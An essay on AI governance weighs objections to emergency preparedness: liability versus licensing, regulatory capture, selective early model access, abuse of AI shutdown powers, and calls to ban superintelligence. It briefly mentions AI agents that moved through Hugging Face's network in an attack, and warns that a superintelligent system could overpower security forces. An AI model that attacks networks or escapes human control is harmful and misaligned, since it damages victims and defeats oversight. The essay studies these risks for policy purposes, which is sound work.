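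According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks prefers product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, to government approval. The European Union's strict liability rules start to apply on 9 December 2026. The threat of lawsuits gives a company a reason to test its own models without waiting for an official. But a victim can sue only after finding out whose AI did the damage, which took Hugging Face several days in July even with expert help. A company also can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it is worth. Liability would therefore work better in a country that already had good investigators and incident reports.

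Sacks is probably right that voluntary checks tend to become compulsory. Once officials can measure a danger, people will expect them to act on it. Congress could slow this by giving a testing framework an expiry date and requiring a vote before any part of it becomes compulsory. Even some opponents of regulation may accept voluntary measures. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the White House's later voluntary commitments with AI companies a positive step in many ways.

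### Who writes the rules

AI companies know more about frontier models than anyone else, so officials preparing for an emergency will ask them for help. The companies may then shape the preparations to suit themselves.

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) study how regulatory capture might happen. They define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, which excludes both bad rules that officials devise on their own and good rules that companies asked for. In early 2024, they held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, including congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

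The experts worried most about companies influencing which problems officials discuss and how officials define them, a concern that came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. A company can do this by running workshops for policymakers on what counts as an AI risk, or by publishing a safety policy that legislators later treat as the standard. Direct lobbying came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control over information in 9.

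Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Most thought capture would lead to rules that were too weak, or to no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors. One of them said this made no sense in an industry with "billion-dollar training runs", because that cost was already a far higher barrier to new entrants than regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them nothing and force rivals to catch up.

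When these interviews took place, the United States, Britain and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. The researchers also chose some of the experts through their own contacts. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they might disagree about whether companies had captured a given rule. The study is more useful for identifying how companies gain influence than for measuring how much they have.

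Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* makes the opposite complaint, that Executive Order 14409 could give large firms too much protection from competition. The order doesn't define the "trusted partners" who can receive a model early, limit how long their early access lasts, or specify when everyone else gets the model. The government and a few companies could therefore keep a model to themselves indefinitely. Treasury and other agencies are to design the system "with AI developers", and the order mentions no other group. The law firm A&O Shearman also noted that the order has no criteria for choosing partners, and advised companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances.

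A compulsory system would not necessarily solve this. Just Security argues that it would lock in the same advantages and let leading firms use the government's authority to keep out competitors. It notes that OpenAI was already planning to ask for mandatory evaluations. OpenAI may also think that testing is necessary, and the request alone does not show its motive.

The fight over the order lends some support to both complaints. Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded the White House to call off the first version, while OpenAI supported it. That fits the experts' fear of weak rules, because a few rich men stopped a mild measure with phone calls. But Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that compete with OpenAI, and they may have expected the order to help it. Either way, a handful of people had access to the White House that a hospital or a small software company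 did not.

Early access lets the chosen partners fix their software first, but Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that those left out may be less ready for new attacks. Officials could make this fairer by publishing the selection criteria, letting hospitals and smaller firms apply, and setting a date by which all defenders get access.

Wei and colleagues give the best reply to the wider objection. They recommend building technical expertise in government as a first defence against capture. Officials without their own testers have to take a company's word for what its model can do, so delaying preparation would leave companies with more influence. Building this expertise can create conflicts of interest, because many qualified people come from AI companies or will go to work for them later. One expert expected industry to be eager to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Strict limits on changing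 jobs would reduce these conflicts but make hiring harder.

Paying outsiders to check companies does not remove the problem. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, argues that the September accord lets companies decide how much oversight they have. Some of the experts had already warned that AI auditors might not be independent enough. Companies could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose each company's auditor. Publishing lists of meetings with lobbyists would be easier, but most of the experts doubted that openness alone would do much.

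### Powers that a leader could abuse

A government could also use a power to shut down AI systems to silence opponents. In January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government ordered telephone and internet companies to cut off their customers. Vodafone said Egyptian law allowed the authorities to issue the order and that the company had to comply. Most of the country lost internet access for about five days. Millions of people now use AI systems to find news, write and organise their work, so a future leader might want to switch off these systems too.

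Selective use could be even more dangerous than a general shutdown. A president might shut down an opposition-friendly company's systems, citing safety, while the government's own model kept running. A leader trying to stay in office illegally would then have the most capable AI in the country and could deny it to everyone else. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons has shown that officials may use their power over an AI company for purposes other than safety. Just Security accuses the second Trump administration of a broader pattern of controlling access to money, goods and information to reward allies and punish enemies.

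Supporters of preparation can reply that leaders will claim drastic powers in an emergency whether or not anyone has drafted them, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills. A legislature that writes the powers beforehand can attach limits while nobody is frightened. This is a good argument in a country with independent courts and a legislature willing to oppose the government, but it is weaker elsewhere. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree during the pandemic without setting an end date. Parliament withdrew that power in June, but also made it easier for the government to declare a new kind of health emergency.

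Several safeguards can go into the law in advance. The table suggests how each could apply to an AI shutdown order.

| Safeguard | Rule for an AI shutdown order | What has happened with similar rules |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | The order ends after seven days unless the legislature votes to extend it | British emergency regulations last 30 days at most. US presidents can renew a national emergency every year, and one declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force |
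| Cancellation | A simple majority of legislators can end the order, and the leader has no veto | South Korea's parliament voted down martial law within hours in 2024. Congress voted in 2019 to end Trump's border emergency, but he vetoed the decision |
| Court review | A judge with security clearance hears the company's case within days | The Supreme Court rejected Trump's emergency tariffs about a year after they began |
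| Reports | A committee from several parties receives the reasons and evidence within 48 hours | US presidents usually report sending troops into hostilities, but Congress has rarely stopped them |
| Narrow purpose | The order names the system and the danger, and covers the government's own copies | Britain's emergency regulations cannot ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act |

South Korea is the most encouraging case. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. The constitution required him to lift it if a majority of the members asked. Some members climbed fences to get in, the 190 who voted were unanimous in demanding that he lift it, and he did so before dawn. The rule worked because it was simple and enough members could reach the chamber. An AI emergency might disrupt telephones and transport, so a legislature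 should decide beforehand where it will meet and how it will tell its members.

The American examples are less encouraging. A president who can renew an emergency alone faces almost no time limit, and a legislature that needs two-thirds of both chambers to overcome a veto will rarely end one. Whether an order expires by default therefore matters more than how many days it lasts. If it expires unless legislators vote to extend it, the leader has to persuade them, rather than legislators having to organise a vote to end it in the middle of a crisis.

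Time limits on emergency powers could cause trouble in a real emergency, because a model may still be dangerous after seven days. Legislators would have to judge secret technical evidence quickly, possibly with advice from the same officials who asked for the powers. The committee should therefore have its own technical adviser who has already taken part in an exercise and has clearance to see the evidence.

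### Response in place of prevention

ControlAI objects that no amount of readiness will help against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, argues that export controls and pre-release tests "fall far short" of the threat, because a superintelligent system could overpower a country's security forces. He wants an international ban, and in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) he urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

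Bilge adds that testing can't prove a model safe and can itself be dangerous, because an agent that can use computers has to run on one during the test. Many of the agents in the July attack were still in training rather than being tested.

The former British defence secretary Des Browne takes a similar view of AISI in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He praises the institute but says it can't defend the country against superintelligence, since it only does research and tests models that companies choose to share. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence development at home and then persuade other countries to join.

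Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, say that AI will transform society, but that people and organisations will adapt more slowly than the technology improves. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence, not only attempts to make the models safe or restrict access to them. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central.

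Kapoor and colleagues also complain that some of the industry's harshest critics concentrate on slowing down AI because they share its chief executives' belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving existing institutions for their own sake, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

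The two sides disagree partly about whether AI will soon improve itself without much human help. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously, but in their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected papers written by AI agents, which suggests that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The researchers acknowledge that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to check. They plan to repeat the test regularly, which is wise because the result may not hold for next year's models.

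Slow-moving institutions may also protect people less than Kapoor and colleagues hope. A hospital takes time to adopt a new AI system, which delays some of the risks along with the benefits. But it also takes time to repair its software, which could leave it behind attackers. The July agents needed less than a day to move through much of Hugging Face's network.

Kapoor and colleagues' claim that resilience is neglected has some support. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly argues that people discuss building AI and aligning it with human values in great detail but say little about preparing society to absorb it. However, Kapoor and colleagues made the claim while announcing a new research organisation that will work on resilience, so they have an interest in people believing it. The claim also seems less true of cybersecurity, the subject of most of Trump's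 June order, than of other dangers.

A ban would itself require a great deal of preparation, because governments would need inspectors, analysts and agreements with other countries before it began. Miotti thinks governments could enforce a ban because so few companies make the necessary equipment. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and most of the best designs come from Nvidia. Satellites can also see large data centres. Governments would use this information to find violations and respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence work. Miotti also warns that within a few years superintelligence might need so little computing power that nobody could monitor its development, which makes his own proposal a case for building some capacity early.

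Others want to delay superintelligence without banning it permanently. The AI Futures Project, a research group, proposes holding it back until 2040 so that the world can get ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That would give the world more time to build resilience, but governments would still need a way to check that everyone had slowed down.

Preparing to respond to a crisis may make governments less interested in preventing one. Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy is the best precedent, because officials planned to cope with deaths that they had hardly tried to prevent. There is little sign so far that AI testing has had the same effect on legislators. Miotti counts more than 150 in Britain and Canada who have warned about extinction from superintelligence and called for binding limits, even though Britain has one of the world's best-known testing institutes. But those legislators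 have not yet obtained a ban, and ministers could respond to calls for one by pointing to the institute. Officials could guard against this by ending every emergency exercise with a discussion of what would have prevented the emergency, and by publishing a list of dangers that their tests can't rule out.

### Which objections count against preparing at all?

Only the licensing objection, taken to its extreme, is an argument against preparing at all. Someone who thinks compulsory licensing would do more damage than any likely AI accident could consistently oppose even a small testing centre, because a later government could build a licensing system on it. Sacks doesn't seem to go that far, since he accepted a 30-day voluntary review. In practice, his objection applies to long reviews and open-ended frameworks.

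If ControlAI's objection is right, most response plans would be useless against a superintelligence that nobody could stop, but they could still help against AI-assisted crime or agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. The objection also strengthens the case for learning where the most powerful computers are. It supports adding prevention to preparedness work, and it is an argument against any minister who treats a good emergency plan as a reason to let development continue.

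The other three objections concern how governments prepare. Uncertainty about the next crisis is a good reason to avoid expensive equipment that would help in only one scenario, but little reason to avoid keeping a list of phone numbers or a team that can switch tasks. Company influence is a reason to avoid secret criteria, partner lists drawn up in private, and auditors who depend on the firms they check. The danger of abuse applies most strongly to compulsory powers. A country whose courts and legislature can't restrain its leader may be safer without a new shutdown law, even if it would then be slower to stop a dangerous model.
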